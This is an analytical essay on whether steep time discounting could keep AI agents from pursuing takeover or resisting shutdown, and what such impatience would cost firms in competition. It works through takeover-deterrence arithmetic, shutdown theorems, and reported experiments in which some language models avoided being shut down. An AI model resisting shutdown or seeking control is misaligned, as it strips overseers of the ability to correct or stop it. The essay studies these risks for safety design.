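# Impatient AI Agents and Long-Horizon Work: What Discounting the Future Would Cost in Competition

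## What an impatient agent is and why someone would build one

An impatient AI agent is a program that works toward a goal over many steps and gives a reward less weight the later it arrives, far less than the people or firm it works for would. Some writers on AI safety have proposed building such agents because they worry that a very capable agent with a slightly wrong goal might best achieve it through a long effort to gather resources and escape control. An agent that places almost no value on next year has little reason to start such an effort. But research, infrastructure and most investment also pay off late, so a firm with an impatient agent might lose business to a rival with a patient one. Its engineers would then have a motive to make the agent more patient. No developer has publicly reported releasing an agent that discounts the future this heavily, so most of the evidence on how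 much this would hurt a firm is indirect.

### The arithmetic

Suppose an agent receives a reward r₀ now, r₁ one step later, r₂ after two steps, and so on. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The value of a course of action is then

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

and the agent takes whichever course has the highest expected V. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, defines expected utility by the same sum. Holtman allows γ = 1, which means no discounting at all, but adds that an agent with an endless future generally needs a γ below 1, since otherwise the sum may not come to a definite number. So a discount in an agent's design need not have anything to do with safety. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, a short post on AI control, mentions both motives, a sum that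 converges and a horizon that stays short, and gives 90% per second as an example of how steep the rates can get.

γ is easier to picture when converted to a half-life or an effective horizon. The half-life is the delay after which a reward counts half as much, and it equals ln(½)/ln(γ) steps. The effective horizon is 1/(1−γ), roughly how many steps ahead the agent takes into account. It is also the sum of all the weights, so a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.95 per turn, the half-life is about 13.5 turns and the effective horizon is 20. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, since about 36% of the total weight lies beyond the first 20 turns and about 0.6% beyond the first 100. Raising γ by only 0.04, to 0.99, lengthens the half-life to about 69 turns and the effective horizon to 100.

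Economists and philosophers usually quote a discount rate per year instead. The philosopher Toby Ord writes the weight on time t as e^(−ρt), where ρ is a constant rate. This is the same curve in continuous time, and a high ρ corresponds to a low γ.

### Steps and days

With a γ of 0.95 per turn, the half-life in clock time depends on how long each turn takes. It is a little over two minutes if the agent takes a turn every ten seconds, and nearly two weeks if every turn waits for a colleague's daily reply. Faster hardware shortens the half-life even if γ stays the same.

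An agent that discounts per calendar day instead can seem very short-sighted to people and still plan over a large number of steps. If it has a half-life of one day and takes one step per second, it can take 86,400 steps before a reward loses half its value. Its discount factor per step is about 0.999992, which gives an effective horizon of about 125,000 steps.

The choice matters for safety because an agent can get around a discount per step. If one available action is "wait thirty days", a month passes but the agent discounts for only one step. A slow plan with few actions is then discounted less than a quick job with many small ones. To prevent this, the designer has to tie the discount to a clock that the agent can't tamper with. *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, a forum post, suggests two ways to do this. The designer could correlate some internal process of the model with real time,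 or add hardware that generates the time signal locally from a physical process nobody can alter, perhaps radioactive decay.

### Four kinds of short-sightedness

Writers on this subject use "myopia" and "short horizon" for mechanisms that behave differently in practice. For example, these mechanisms can assign different values to a reward of 100 that arrives in 30 steps.

The actual proposal is to put the discount in the agent's own objective. With γ = 0.95, that reward is worth about 21 today, and its weight rises smoothly as the date approaches.

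In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm strengthens actions that led to reward and usually counts later rewards for less. This discount is a setting of the algorithm, and the finished agent may not weigh the future in the same way. A language model that learns only to predict the next fragment of text may still work out where the sentence is heading, because that helps it predict the next fragment. Joe Carlsmith, in a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training, is concerned with systems whose goals extend beyond the end of the training episode. If such systems can arise, training with a low discount factor γ may not produce an impatient agent.

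A limit on lookahead applies to the planner. Holtman's "short time horizon agent" is the clearest example. At every step it builds a model of the world from what it has learned so far, finds the policy that earns the most reward over the next N steps in that model, and acts on it, then repeats the process from the new situation. It acts indefinitely but never plans more than N steps ahead. With N = 20, the reward of 100 counts for nothing today but will count in full ten steps from now. In the extreme case, only the present step counts. *Open Problems in Myopia*, by Hubinger and a coauthor, calls this "time-limited myopic" and describes it as a discount rate of zero, usually called a discount *factor* of zero. Its typical example is an agent that imitates a human and would never imitate badly now to make its later imitation easier.

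Finally, under a hard deadline, everything counts until a fixed date and nothing counts after it. *Can time preferences make AI safe?* applies this to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whose utility permanently drops to zero at a chosen moment. If the deadline falls at step 20, the reward of 100 is worthless throughout. Holtman also describes a plain run-time limit, which is easy to confuse with a deadline but doesn't make the agent less patient. An interlock stops the agent after a maximum number of steps, but the interlock is missing from the world model in which the agent plans, so the agent plans as if it would run forever.

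These mechanisms also differ in how stable they are. When an agent measures delay afresh from each present moment, only an exponential discount such as γ^t preserves its ranking of two dated rewards over time. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Against Discount Rates*, gives an example of a reversal under other curves: in 2008 someone pays a dollar to get option A in 2011 rather than option B in 2010, then in 2009 pays another dollar to switch back. Miller and Yampolskiy warn in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that an AI with preferences like these might try to modify or constrain its future self. A moving lookahead window has the same flaw. An agent that looks 20 steps ahead prefers a reward of 1 at step 20 to a reward of 10 at step 21, but reverses that preference once the window moves forward by one step. Holtman's design reduces the risk that the agent will interfere with its future self,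 because it plans without a learned model of its own computing core and so doesn't account for the coming change in its preferences. A fixed calendar deadline doesn't cause these reversals because the date doesn't move.

### Why a late payoff makes a plan not worth starting

An early argument for steep discounting, made in a comment on the online forum LessWrong, was about trade. Another reader had asked whether the commenter accepted that even a 1% discount rate implies that people with lower rates will determine almost the entire future. The commenter did, and concluded that the machines should be the impatient party. On this view, very patient agents are hard to control through market incentives, whereas an impatient agent spends what it earns and so continues to need its human partners. A critic replied that the machine would soon have all the bargaining power. The commenter disagreed,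 because agents with a high discount rate have little interest in investing. This reasoning works well enough with humans on one side and machines on the other, but when several developers compete, it favours whoever builds the patient machine.

The February 2019 LessWrong post *Limiting an AGI's Context Temporally*, by the user EulersApprentice, described the idea in terms of half-lives (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that matches human ability in every area). The post's example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. A ten-minute phone call could start a scheme to take over the world and make an astronomical number of them, but the scheme would take half a year. An agent with a short enough half-life would value those future paperclips less than the few it could make during the call. By the post's rough estimate, a delay of 100 half-lives would cancel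 even the gain from seizing the whole Earth.

EulersApprentice meant this for prototypes. Developers would test a system with a very short half-life, learn what was wrong with its goals, and lengthen the half-life as their confidence grew, until the finished system was about as patient as people are. The plan made lengthening the half-life depend on that confidence, but a developer under commercial pressure has other reasons to do it.

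A similar argument applies to the oracle. A deceptive strategy takes time to devise and more time to work, and in the meantime the oracle gives up some reward to get a larger one later. If the deadline comes before the larger reward, the strategy has no value to the oracle. *Can time preferences make AI safe?* adds that the oracle might even disclose the strategy to its operators if doing so brought it a near-term reward.

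Holtman lists three safety benefits of the short-time-horizon agent. It never starts a plan that invests in new capabilities whose benefits arrive only after more than N steps, so overseers can more easily work out where its actions lead. Mistakes in its reward function about distant events don't immediately affect safety. In an all-out fight, its human opponents could exploit its short-sightedness. The first benefit is also the commercial problem, because a research laboratory's work is largely to invest in capabilities whose benefits arrive late.

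This argument depends on conditions that may not hold. Discounting shrinks a distant gain but never makes it negative, so an agent may still take the first step of a drastic plan if doing so sacrifices no reward. An impatient agent may also accumulate power for immediate reward. If controlling more machines this hour earns it more reward this hour, it needs no patience to keep expanding. Finally, the discount has to be steep relative to the *fastest* drastic plan. A more capable agent would presumably have faster plans, so a half-life that is short enough for one generation may be too long for the next.

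Discounting also gives an agent an incentive to pursue time travel if it assigns any chance to it, because γ^t gives the past more weight than the present when extended backwards. Yudkowsky credits this argument to Carl Shulman. The problem seems minor, and a designer could probably remove it by giving no weight to anything before the agent's start.

Impatience can also cause harm, because a discount shrinks late harms by the same factor as late gains. In 2008, Yudkowsky objected to designs for an AGI with a thousand-year planning horizon because it would let the galaxy explode in year 1,001. In a comment on the half-life post, a reader imagined the agent throwing a brick at someone because the impact was only two seconds away. EulersApprentice accepted that risk, reasoning that a thrown brick is evidence about what went wrong with the agent's goals and is better than an agent patient enough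 to take over the world. This seems right for a closely watched prototype, but it is much less reassuring for an agent that runs a chemical plant, where the harm from skipped maintenance may take years to show.

### A preference the designers do not share

Many philosophers think pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less merely because it comes later, is unjustified. Frank Ramsey called it ethically indefensible in 1928. Yudkowsky likens it to racial discrimination, since a 5% annual discount rate makes clean water for a poor family in 2008 5% more important than clean water for a similar family in 2009. Designers who agree with them would be giving the agent a preference they reject, purely to control it.

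A commenter on the half-life post objected to that mismatch. The commenter wrote that an artificial limit is fine for an early prototype, but one that does not reflect what people really want will not last, because it makes the agent less effective. At first the commenter expected a competent AI to notice the limit and remove it. EulersApprentice replied that the discount is part of what the agent values, not a constraint on it, so an agent that cares only about immediate results gains nothing by making itself more patient. This reply seems sound for an exponential discount.

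The commenter then fell back on the argument that an AI that achieves less than it could will be replaced by one that achieves more, whatever the first one values. The pressure to replace it comes from competitors, customers and the developer's own staff. How strong that pressure gets depends first on how much worse the discount makes the agent at the work people want done, and whether they can see the difference. It then depends on whether developers would keep accepting the loss. They might accept a small loss for years even in a fierce market, and a large one too if law or agreement held their rivals to the same discount.

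## What impatience costs a single agent in theory

Suppose an agent has no rivals and discounts by the clock, with a half-life of h days. It can start a project that costs C today and returns B after d days. Today the return is worth B × 2^(−d/h) to the agent, so it starts the project only if

B/C > 2^(d/h).

The agent will act for a return one half-life away only if the return is more than double the cost, and for a return ten half-lives away only if it is more than a thousand times the cost. The same condition applies to takeover plans, so a half-life short enough to rule one out also determines how much useful work the agent will refuse.

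### The half-life calculation

EulersApprentice's figure of 100 half-lives comes from an estimated takeover gain of about 2^100. The estimate starts with the mass of the Earth, about 6 × 10^27 grams, and adds a couple of orders of magnitude for the benefit of working undisturbed afterwards, which gives roughly 10^30, or about 2^100. The paperclip maker's scheme takes half a year, or about 182 days, so the half-life h has to be below about 1.8 days for 100 half-lives to fit.

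An agent with that half-life is a poor investor. It accepts a tenfold return only if the wait is shorter than log₂10 ≈ 3.3 half-lives, or about 6 days. It will wait at most 12 days for a hundredfold return, 1.8 days for a doubling, and 12 hours for a 20% profit.

More generally, let a useful project return R times its cost after a delay d, and let a takeover return G times its cost after a delay T. The agent accepts the project if h is at least d/log₂R, and it declines the takeover if h is at most T/log₂G. A half-life that does both exists only if

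d/T ≤ log R / log G.

For a tenfold return and a takeover worth 2^100, the right-hand side is about 0.033, so the useful project can take at most about a thirtieth as long as the takeover.

d/log₂R is the average time a project takes to double its stake, so the condition means that the useful project has to multiply its stake faster than the takeover does. A discount ranks plans like these by growth rate, regardless of whether they are harmful. This is awkward because the takeover is dangerous precisely because it is an extraordinarily good investment. In the example, the takeover doubles the agent's stake every 1.8 days, while a project that multiplies the stake tenfold in a year doubles it every 110 days. A discount could permit that project and still rule out the takeover only if the takeover took at least thirty years.

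Much of the difficulty comes from the size of 2^100. EulersApprentice's agent values every paperclip equally, but a designer could cap the goal so that no outcome is worth more than a million times the work the agent gives up for it. A million is about 2^20, so half a year now has to contain only 20 half-lives. The half-life can rise to about 9 days, and the agent will wait up to about 30 days for a tenfold return. It would still refuse the year-long project unless the takeover needed at least six years. To get the agent to wait three months for a tenfold return, the designer would have to lower the cap to about a hundredfold, and the cap would then do more than the discounting to make the takeover unattractive.

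These figures are all break-even points, with no safety margin. If the designer wants the discounted takeover to be worth a thousandth as much as ordinary work, the takeover delay has to contain ten more half-lives. That shortens the longest acceptable wait for a tenfold return from 6 days to 5.5 in the uncapped case, and from 30 days to 20 in the capped case.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The calculation assumes one payment followed by one return. If the agent can spread the cost evenly over the life of the project, it discounts the later costs too, and will wait about nine days for a tenfold return instead of six. A project that pays an income along the way is also more attractive than one that pays at the end. But with a half-life of 1.8 days, even a steady income that lasts forever is worth only h/ln 2, or about 2.6 days of that income. The agent therefore refuses any investment that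 takes longer than that to earn back its cost, however long the income would continue afterwards. It might still complete a two-year project if every stage repaid its own cost within days, which is the idea behind step-by-step rewards.

A takeover can also benefit the agent before it is complete. Suppose the agent can reinvest whatever it controls, so that its resources double every D days. Holding them for t days before using them multiplies their discounted value by 2^(t/D − t/h). The agent therefore prefers to use its resources now if D is longer than h, but if D is shorter, growing first is always better, and the discount gives no protection until something else stops the growth. In the uncapped example, the threshold is a doubling time of 1.8 days. Factories don't grow that fast, but a program that copies itself onto poorly defended machines could.

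The assumption that a takeover would take half a year is probably the most fragile, because the safe half-life is directly proportional to that delay. If a takeover were six times faster, the half-life would have to be one-sixth as long. The size of the takeover gain matters much less, because it affects the safe half-life only through its logarithm. In the uncapped case, a designer who underestimates the gain a thousandfold has to shorten the half-life by only 9%.

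| Takeover takes | Gain from takeover | Longest safe half-life | Longest wait for a tenfold return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 2^100 | 1.8 days | 6 days |
| Half a year | a millionfold | 9 days | 30 days |
| 30 days | 2^100 | 7 hours | 1 day |
| 30 days | a millionfold | 1.5 days | 5 days |
| 7 days | 2^100 | 1.7 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 7 days | a millionfold | 8.4 hours | 28 hours |

The designer can safely give the agent a longer half-life if the agent thinks a takeover is unlikely to succeed. If it gives the takeover one chance in a thousand, the expected gain falls by about ten doublings. For a gain of 2^100, this raises the safe half-life only from 1.8 days to 2. Under the millionfold cap, the half-life can double to about 18 days, and the agent will wait two months for a tenfold return. But the designer would need to be confident about those odds, which presumably improve as the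 agent becomes more capable. Useful projects are uncertain too, and the agent will treat a research idea with one chance in ten of a hundredfold return as only a tenfold project.

The threat of punishment adds little deterrence. If a failed takeover leads to permanent shutdown, the agent loses all its future work, but at a half-life of 1.8 days that future is worth only 2.6 days of ordinary reward. Discounting also deters the agent less from plans that require little sacrifice to begin. Each thousandfold reduction in that sacrifice adds about ten half-lives to the delay needed to deter the agent.

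### The largest loss a short horizon can cause

The half-life rule covers one project at a time. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied the more general case of an agent making a long series of choices in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They used a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states and each action earns a reward and affects the odds of the next state. The agent plans with a discount factor γ, but they measured its performance with a higher factor, γ_eval. An agent that perfectly maximises its own steeply discounted reward behaves like this planner, with γ_eval as its principal's discount factor.

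The loss is the gap between the best policy for γ_eval and the policy that the agent follows, with both valued at γ_eval, in whichever starting state the gap is largest. (A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.) If the agent's model of the world is perfect and rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the loss is at most

(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) × R_max.

This equals R_max × [1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)], the maximum reward times the difference between the two effective horizons. If no rewards are negative, raising the discount factor from γ to γ_eval never lowers a policy's value and raises it by at most this amount. The agent's policy is at least as good as the principal's at γ, so the principal's policy can be better at γ_eval by at most the same amount.

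If a principal has γ_eval = 0.99 and its agent has γ = 0.95, their horizons are 100 and 20 steps. The loss is then at most 80 times the maximum reward per step, and the largest possible total is 100 times that reward. Raising the agent's γ to 0.98 reduces the bound to 50. As a share of the largest possible total, the bound is one minus the ratio of the agent's horizon to the principal's. An agent with a half-life of 1.8 days has an effective horizon of about 2.6 days, so if its principal has a horizon of one year, the bound is above 99% and guarantees almost nothing.

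A bound can be looser than anything that could really happen, but this one is not far off. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, worked out the exact worst case for rewards between 0 and 1. Write γ* for the correct discount factor and k for the agent's half-life in steps, rounded up to a whole number. By their Theorem 13, the loss is at most

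(γ*^k + γ*^(k−1) − 1)/(1 − γ*) − γ*^(k−1) × (γ^k + γ^(k−1) − 1)/(γ^(k−1)(1 − γ)).

When γ is close to 1, this is approximately (2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*). With γ = 0.95 and γ* = 0.99, it is about 75, compared with 80 from the simpler bound.

In the situation behind the theorem, the agent chooses between two courses of action. One gives the full reward for about one half-life and nothing afterward, while the other gives nothing for one half-life and then the full reward forever. The agent puts half of its total weight on the first half-life, so it is indifferent between the two, and a tiny extra reward makes it choose the early one. With γ = 0.95, both courses are worth 10 to the agent. To a principal with γ* = 0.99, the early reward is worth about 13 and the late one about 87.

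Few jobs present such a stark choice, and Tětek and colleagues do not suggest that every impatient agent would do this badly. They study worst cases because these show whether anyone can give a formal guarantee about a powerful system. Often the action that brings the most reward this week also brings the most over ten years, and then an impatient agent loses nothing. For the small, finite worlds in these models, David Blackwell proved in 1962 that there is a discount factor above which the best policy stays the same, so more patience would not improve the agent's choices. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identified features of the rewards and transitions between states that limit the loss even when the agent's model is accurate. For example, if every state leaves the agent about equally well placed for the future, it loses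 little by looking only a few steps ahead. Research and infrastructure are much closer to the worst case, since the work brings little reward for a long time and then brings rewards for years.

Tětek and colleagues found that the ability to rewrite its own policy doesn't make an impatient agent worse if it optimises perfectly, since the loss bound is the same. That supports EulersApprentice's view that such an agent has no reason to tamper with its own discount. But if the agent's choices can fall short of the best by an amount ε, self-modification can cause a loss at step t of up to ε/γ^(t−1), capped at total loss. This is because discounting makes a change that ruins the agent far in the future look like a small mistake today, and the steeper the discount, the smaller the mistake looks. With ε = 0.01, the worst case reaches total loss after about 150 steps at γ = 0.95 and about 920 steps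 at γ = 0.99. So impatience may shorten the time for which a self-modifying agent stays reliable, as well as lowering its performance.

### When a short horizon helps

So far the agent has known exactly how its world works. When it has to learn this from limited data, a lower discount factor can improve its performance, even by a patient principal's standards. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) explains that errors in the agent's model build up along a plan. A plan for fifty steps ahead may therefore consist mostly of accumulated errors. A lower discount factor in effect shortens the plan, so fewer errors build up.

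The full bound of Jiang and colleagues adds a term for these errors to the cost of impatience:

(2R_max/(1−γ)²) × √( (1/2n) log(2|S||A||Π|/δ) ).

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The error term grows with γ and shrinks with n, while the loss from impatience shrinks as γ grows and doesn't depend on n, so the discount factor that minimises the bound usually lies between 0 and γ_eval.

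|Π| is the part that Jiang and colleagues added to earlier work. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so barring ties there is a single candidate for the best policy. The number of candidates grows with γ and typically reaches at least |A|^(|S|−2). In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more candidates and little data, the agent is more likely to choose one that only happens to look good, just as a statistician with too many adjustable parameters fits the noise.

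To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds of that size and set γ_eval to 0.99. They gave the planner between 5 and 50 records of random behaviour, each ten steps long. On average, the best planning factor was between 0.4 and 0.65, far below γ_eval. It rose as the planner got more data, both on average and in almost every individual world.

Computing power has a similar effect. In another experiment, the planner had a correct simulator of a puzzle called RockSample but could simulate only a limited number of futures before each move. An intermediate planning depth gave the best results, and the best depth increased as that limit rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

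Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) explain the benefit differently in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*. They studied temporal-difference learning, in which a program repeatedly adjusts its estimate of a state's value toward the reward it receives plus the discounted value of the next state. They proved that lowering the discount factor from γ_eval to γ has the same effect as keeping γ_eval and adding a penalty on large value estimates, once the rewards and the learning rate are rescaled. The penalty's weight is (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ). In experiments on small grids, the lower factor helped most when data were scarce, when the data covered the states evenly, and when the agent's movements were slow to spread over the whole grid.

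In those grid experiments, an ordinary penalty on large parameters helped about as much as the lower discount factor, though the two methods performed differently in some larger problems. A developer who worries about a poor model therefore has other remedies that don't require the agent to give less weight to the future. This weakens the argument that the benefits of a deliberate discount would partly offset the harm it does.

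The benefit also shrinks as the agent improves. Khetarpal and colleagues gave an agent a series of related tasks, with only a few samples from each, and let it carry over what it learned. As its starting model improved, its losses fell and its best planning horizon grew longer. They suggest raising the discount factor slowly as experience accumulates. Jiang and colleagues found that cross-validation, a routine way of tuning a setting on held-out data, picked a nearly ideal discount factor at every data size. An engineer who tuned an agent this way would keep making it more patient as the data grew, without intending to weaken a safety measure.

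Impatience therefore harms an agent least when it understands its world poorly, and such an agent is also unlikely to carry out a takeover. A safety discount matters most for the agents that would lose the most from it.

### Thornley's theorem on patience and shutdown

The half-life calculation concerned a takeover, but a designer might have the more modest goal of building an agent that doesn't resist being turned off. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proves three theorems about why this is difficult for a useful agent, and the third is about patience. Thornley considers an agent with a shutdown button. At each step, a number records how fully the agent achieves its goals, and a history is a list of these numbers that may end in shutdown.

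The theorem assumes that the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent between two histories with the same numbers and the same time of shutdown. The agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. They are also transitive, meaning that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z. Finally, the agent meets a patience condition on a given history. It would give up an amount e at an early step to gain k × e later, and it would turn down an extra e early if that meant losing l × e later.

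Thornley concludes that in every such case the agent is willing to give up e early, either to prevent a later shutdown or to cause one. Completeness leaves three possibilities. If the agent prefers carrying on to being shut down, it prefers giving up e and carrying on with k × e more to carrying on without the sacrifice, so by transitivity it prefers the sacrifice to shutdown. If it prefers shutdown, the same argument in reverse shows that it would give up e to cause shutdown. If it is indifferent, both results follow. The more patient the agent, the smaller k and l can be, so it will sacrifice more for a given later gain.

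Thornley gives the example of an agent whose goal is to discover facts, and argues that to be even slightly useful, it should prefer 101 facts at step two to 50 facts at step one. Such an agent would also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at step two. This requires very little patience, since a discount factor of 0.5 is enough. Any agent with an exponential discount and a γ above zero satisfies the patience condition for large enough k and l, so discounting can't entirely exempt an agent from the theorem and can only reduce how much it will give up to prevent a shutdown.

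Impatience reduces what an agent would sacrifice to avoid being shut down, but how much depends on when the shutdown is due. Suppose an agent earns a steady reward and learns that its operators will shut it down in two weeks. If the value it places on future reward halves with each year of delay, it would give up about 17 months' worth of reward to prevent the shutdown. If that value halves every 1.8 days, it would give up only about 19 minutes' worth. But if the shutdown is due immediately, even the more impatient agent would give up as much as 2.6 days' worth of reward. Blocking a shutdown button may take only seconds, so the agent could still find it worthwhile.

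Thornley considers impatient agents a promising solution but points to the same problem. The more patient an agent is, the more useful it is, but the more it will sacrifice to interfere with the shutdown button. For the approach to work, people would have to make sure that interfering always requires a greater sacrifice than the agent will accept. Thornley also notes that the agent must be useful as well as safe to shut down, because developers may otherwise choose to build a useful agent without that safety.

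### Thorstad's reply

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that results like these show much about catastrophic risk. Thorstad mainly criticises Thornley's first theorem, which holds that an agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the effects of doing so. Thorstad objects first that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would end badly, so the agent may come to prefer shutdown. The second objection is that an agent that cares about human wishes will see a difference between ignoring a request and never receiving one. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when asked.

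Thornley's third theorem doesn't use that assumption, so the objection doesn't refute it. The agent would weigh its aversion to disobeying against what it would gain by disobeying. Thornley had already discussed training agents to have this aversion and worried that it might be too weak or too narrow. For instance, an agent might learn to avoid only the forms of interference its trainers had thought of. Thorstad thinks this is a serious worry only if one already assumes that the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe and ignore emphatic requests to stop. The main question is how reliably ordinary training makes an agent respect such requests.

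The experiments that Thorstad reviews leave this open. Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen language models, partway through a set of maths problems, that a script would soon shut them down. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. None of these tasks involved a catastrophe, and misunderstanding instructions is a different problem from knowingly defying them.

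If Thorstad is right, a patient agent would usually stop when asked, and a steep discount would add little safety relative to what is lost by using it. But one of Thorstad's arguments works poorly for an agent that already has the discount. The argument is that a shutdown request would persuade the agent that carrying on risks a disaster. With a half-life of 1.8 days, a disaster 30 days away counts for about one ninety-thousandth of its full weight, so the warning would barely affect the agent's choice. The discount makes an agent less willing to give things up to avoid shutdown, but also less responsive to the reasons for shutting down.

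Another theorem that Thorstad discusses, by Krakovna and Kramar, also depends on patience. They show that when the discount factor is high enough, a reward function that favours shutdown can be turned into one that opposes it by swapping two of its rewards. If training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data, a patient agent will then often resist shutdown in unfamiliar situations. Thorstad rejects the assumption that these reward functions are equally likely, since a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake. The theorem may not apply to an impatient agent at all.

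The second part of Thorstad's argument concerns the performance lost to safety designs, often called a safety tax. Its example is an alternative to discounting. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent would ignore how likely each length is and try to do well whatever the length. Thornley argues that this would keep the agent useful while giving it no reason to prolong its own operation.

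Cullen and colleagues trained agents along these lines in small grid games where the agent collects coins. Thorstad imagines a game that lasts two steps but runs for three more if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button when the longer game offers more coins. The specially trained agent chooses at random between the long game and the short one, then collects as many coins as it can. It gets a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, which compares its play only with other play of the same length. Yet the number of coins it loses by choosing at random grows without limit as the longer game offers more. They acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

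The agent always loses less than half of what was available in this game, because it still plays the long version half the time. With ten equally likely lengths, the loss could approach 90%. That is comparable to the worst cases for a steep discount, but the losses occur on different work. An agent trained in Thornley's way can still invest early in a game for coins that come late, but it loses out when the best move is to keep itself running. An agent with a half-life of 1.8 days would refuse most slow investments even if nobody threatened to turn it off.

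## Models of competition between patient and impatient actors

An impatient agent with no rivals loses only the projects it refuses. If it has rivals, they can take up those projects and grow while it does not. Economists have studied this kind of competition since the 1920s, mostly among households rather than machines. In the simplest models, the most patient household ends up owning all the capital.

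### Ramsey's conjecture

Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) imagines families that live forever, work, and earn interest at a rate r on the capital they own. Each family discounts future enjoyment at its own constant rate ρ. If r is higher than ρ, the family gains by postponing some of its spending, so it saves and grows richer. If r is lower than ρ, it spends more than its income, using up its capital and borrowing as much as lenders allow, and its consumption falls each year.

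Saving also lowers the interest rate, r, because r equals the output added by the last unit of capital, and each extra unit adds less than the one before. Suppose three families have discount rates of 2%, 4% and 8%, and capital is scarce enough for r to be 10%. All three save, so r falls. Once r drops below 8%, the least patient family starts to run down its wealth, and below 4% the middle family does too. The most patient family keeps saving until r reaches 2%, then holds its capital steady. At that rate, the other two have no reason to own any capital.

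In Ramsey's own version, enjoyment has a maximum, called bliss, and families stop saving once they can afford it. Several patient families can therefore share the capital, with the interest rate r above all their discount rates. Less patient families borrow against their future wages until they have only enough left to live on. Ramsey concluded that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". This describes an equilibrium, and Ramsey did not prove that an economy would reach it. Even in the simpler case where all families are equally patient, he thought reaching equilibrium might take centuries.

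### The proofs and their exceptions

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, added a ban on borrowing. The economy then has a single steady state, in which the most patient household owns everything and each of the others consumes exactly its wage. In Bewley's (1982) model, which allows unrestricted borrowing, consumption falls to zero in finite time for all but the most patient households. Impatient households are thus better off in the long run when they cannot borrow.

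Owning all the capital does not necessarily make a household much richer. Suppose capital earns a third of output, 5% of the capital stock wears out each year, and the most patient household, which owns all the capital, has a discount rate of 2%. In an economy of two households that work equally, the owner consumes only about 29% more than the other. With a hundred such households, it consumes about fifteen times as much as each of the rest. The other households survive by selling their labour, but a firm that has run down its capital may have nothing left to sell, so the outcome for firms could be harsher.

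Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that an economy under Becker's rule does reach the resting point, wherever it starts. They assumed:

- a fixed, finite number of households that live forever, supply equal labour and foresee all future wages and interest rates;
- one product, which households can consume or turn into capital, and diminishing returns to capital;
- no borrowing, and no household or firm large enough to influence prices;
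- constant discount rates, with one household strictly more patient than the rest.

Under these conditions, every household except the most patient one owns nothing from some finite date onward. The interest rate, net of depreciation, converges to the most patient household's discount rate.

The proof also treats time as continuous. When time moves in discrete steps, the result can fail. Under standard assumptions, economists have proved only that each less patient household keeps returning to zero wealth, and it may acquire capital in between. The economy may cycle or behave chaotically. Mitra and Sorger describe an example by Michael Stern in which less patient households never lose their capital for good, and one by Becker, Dubey and Mitra in which even the most patient household repeatedly drops to zero. Presumably, when wages fluctuate, even an impatient household has a reason to save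 in a good period for the lean one that follows. That would help a household slightly less patient than its neighbours, but an agent that barely values next week has little reason to save for it.

Population growth can also let less patient households keep some capital. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) studied an economy that new households keep entering without any wealth. They proved that, if capital and labour can substitute for each other and utility has a standard form, the economy has a single stationary state in per-capita terms. Depending on the economy, either the most patient households own everything in that state or less patient ones keep some of the capital. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can shift an economy from the first outcome to the second. Population growth probably helps less patient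 households because newcomers spread capital more thinly, which keeps the interest rate above the most patient household's discount rate. Other households with discount rates below that interest rate then also have a reason to save.

In *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998), some owners die in each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience is random. More patient people are still richer on average, but no dynasty stays patient long enough to collect all the wealth.

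These exceptions would barely help an owner with the kind of discount proposed for safety. A half-life of 1.8 days, the figure from the takeover example, corresponds to a discount rate of about 14,000% a year. No plausible population growth would raise the interest rate that high.

### Accurate beliefs as a substitute for patience

The families in Ramsey's model know the future. When the future is uncertain, a patient owner can lose its wealth through bad bets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives when markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event. If some of these claims are missing, a person's taste for risk can also affect survival, and people with accurate beliefs may not win.

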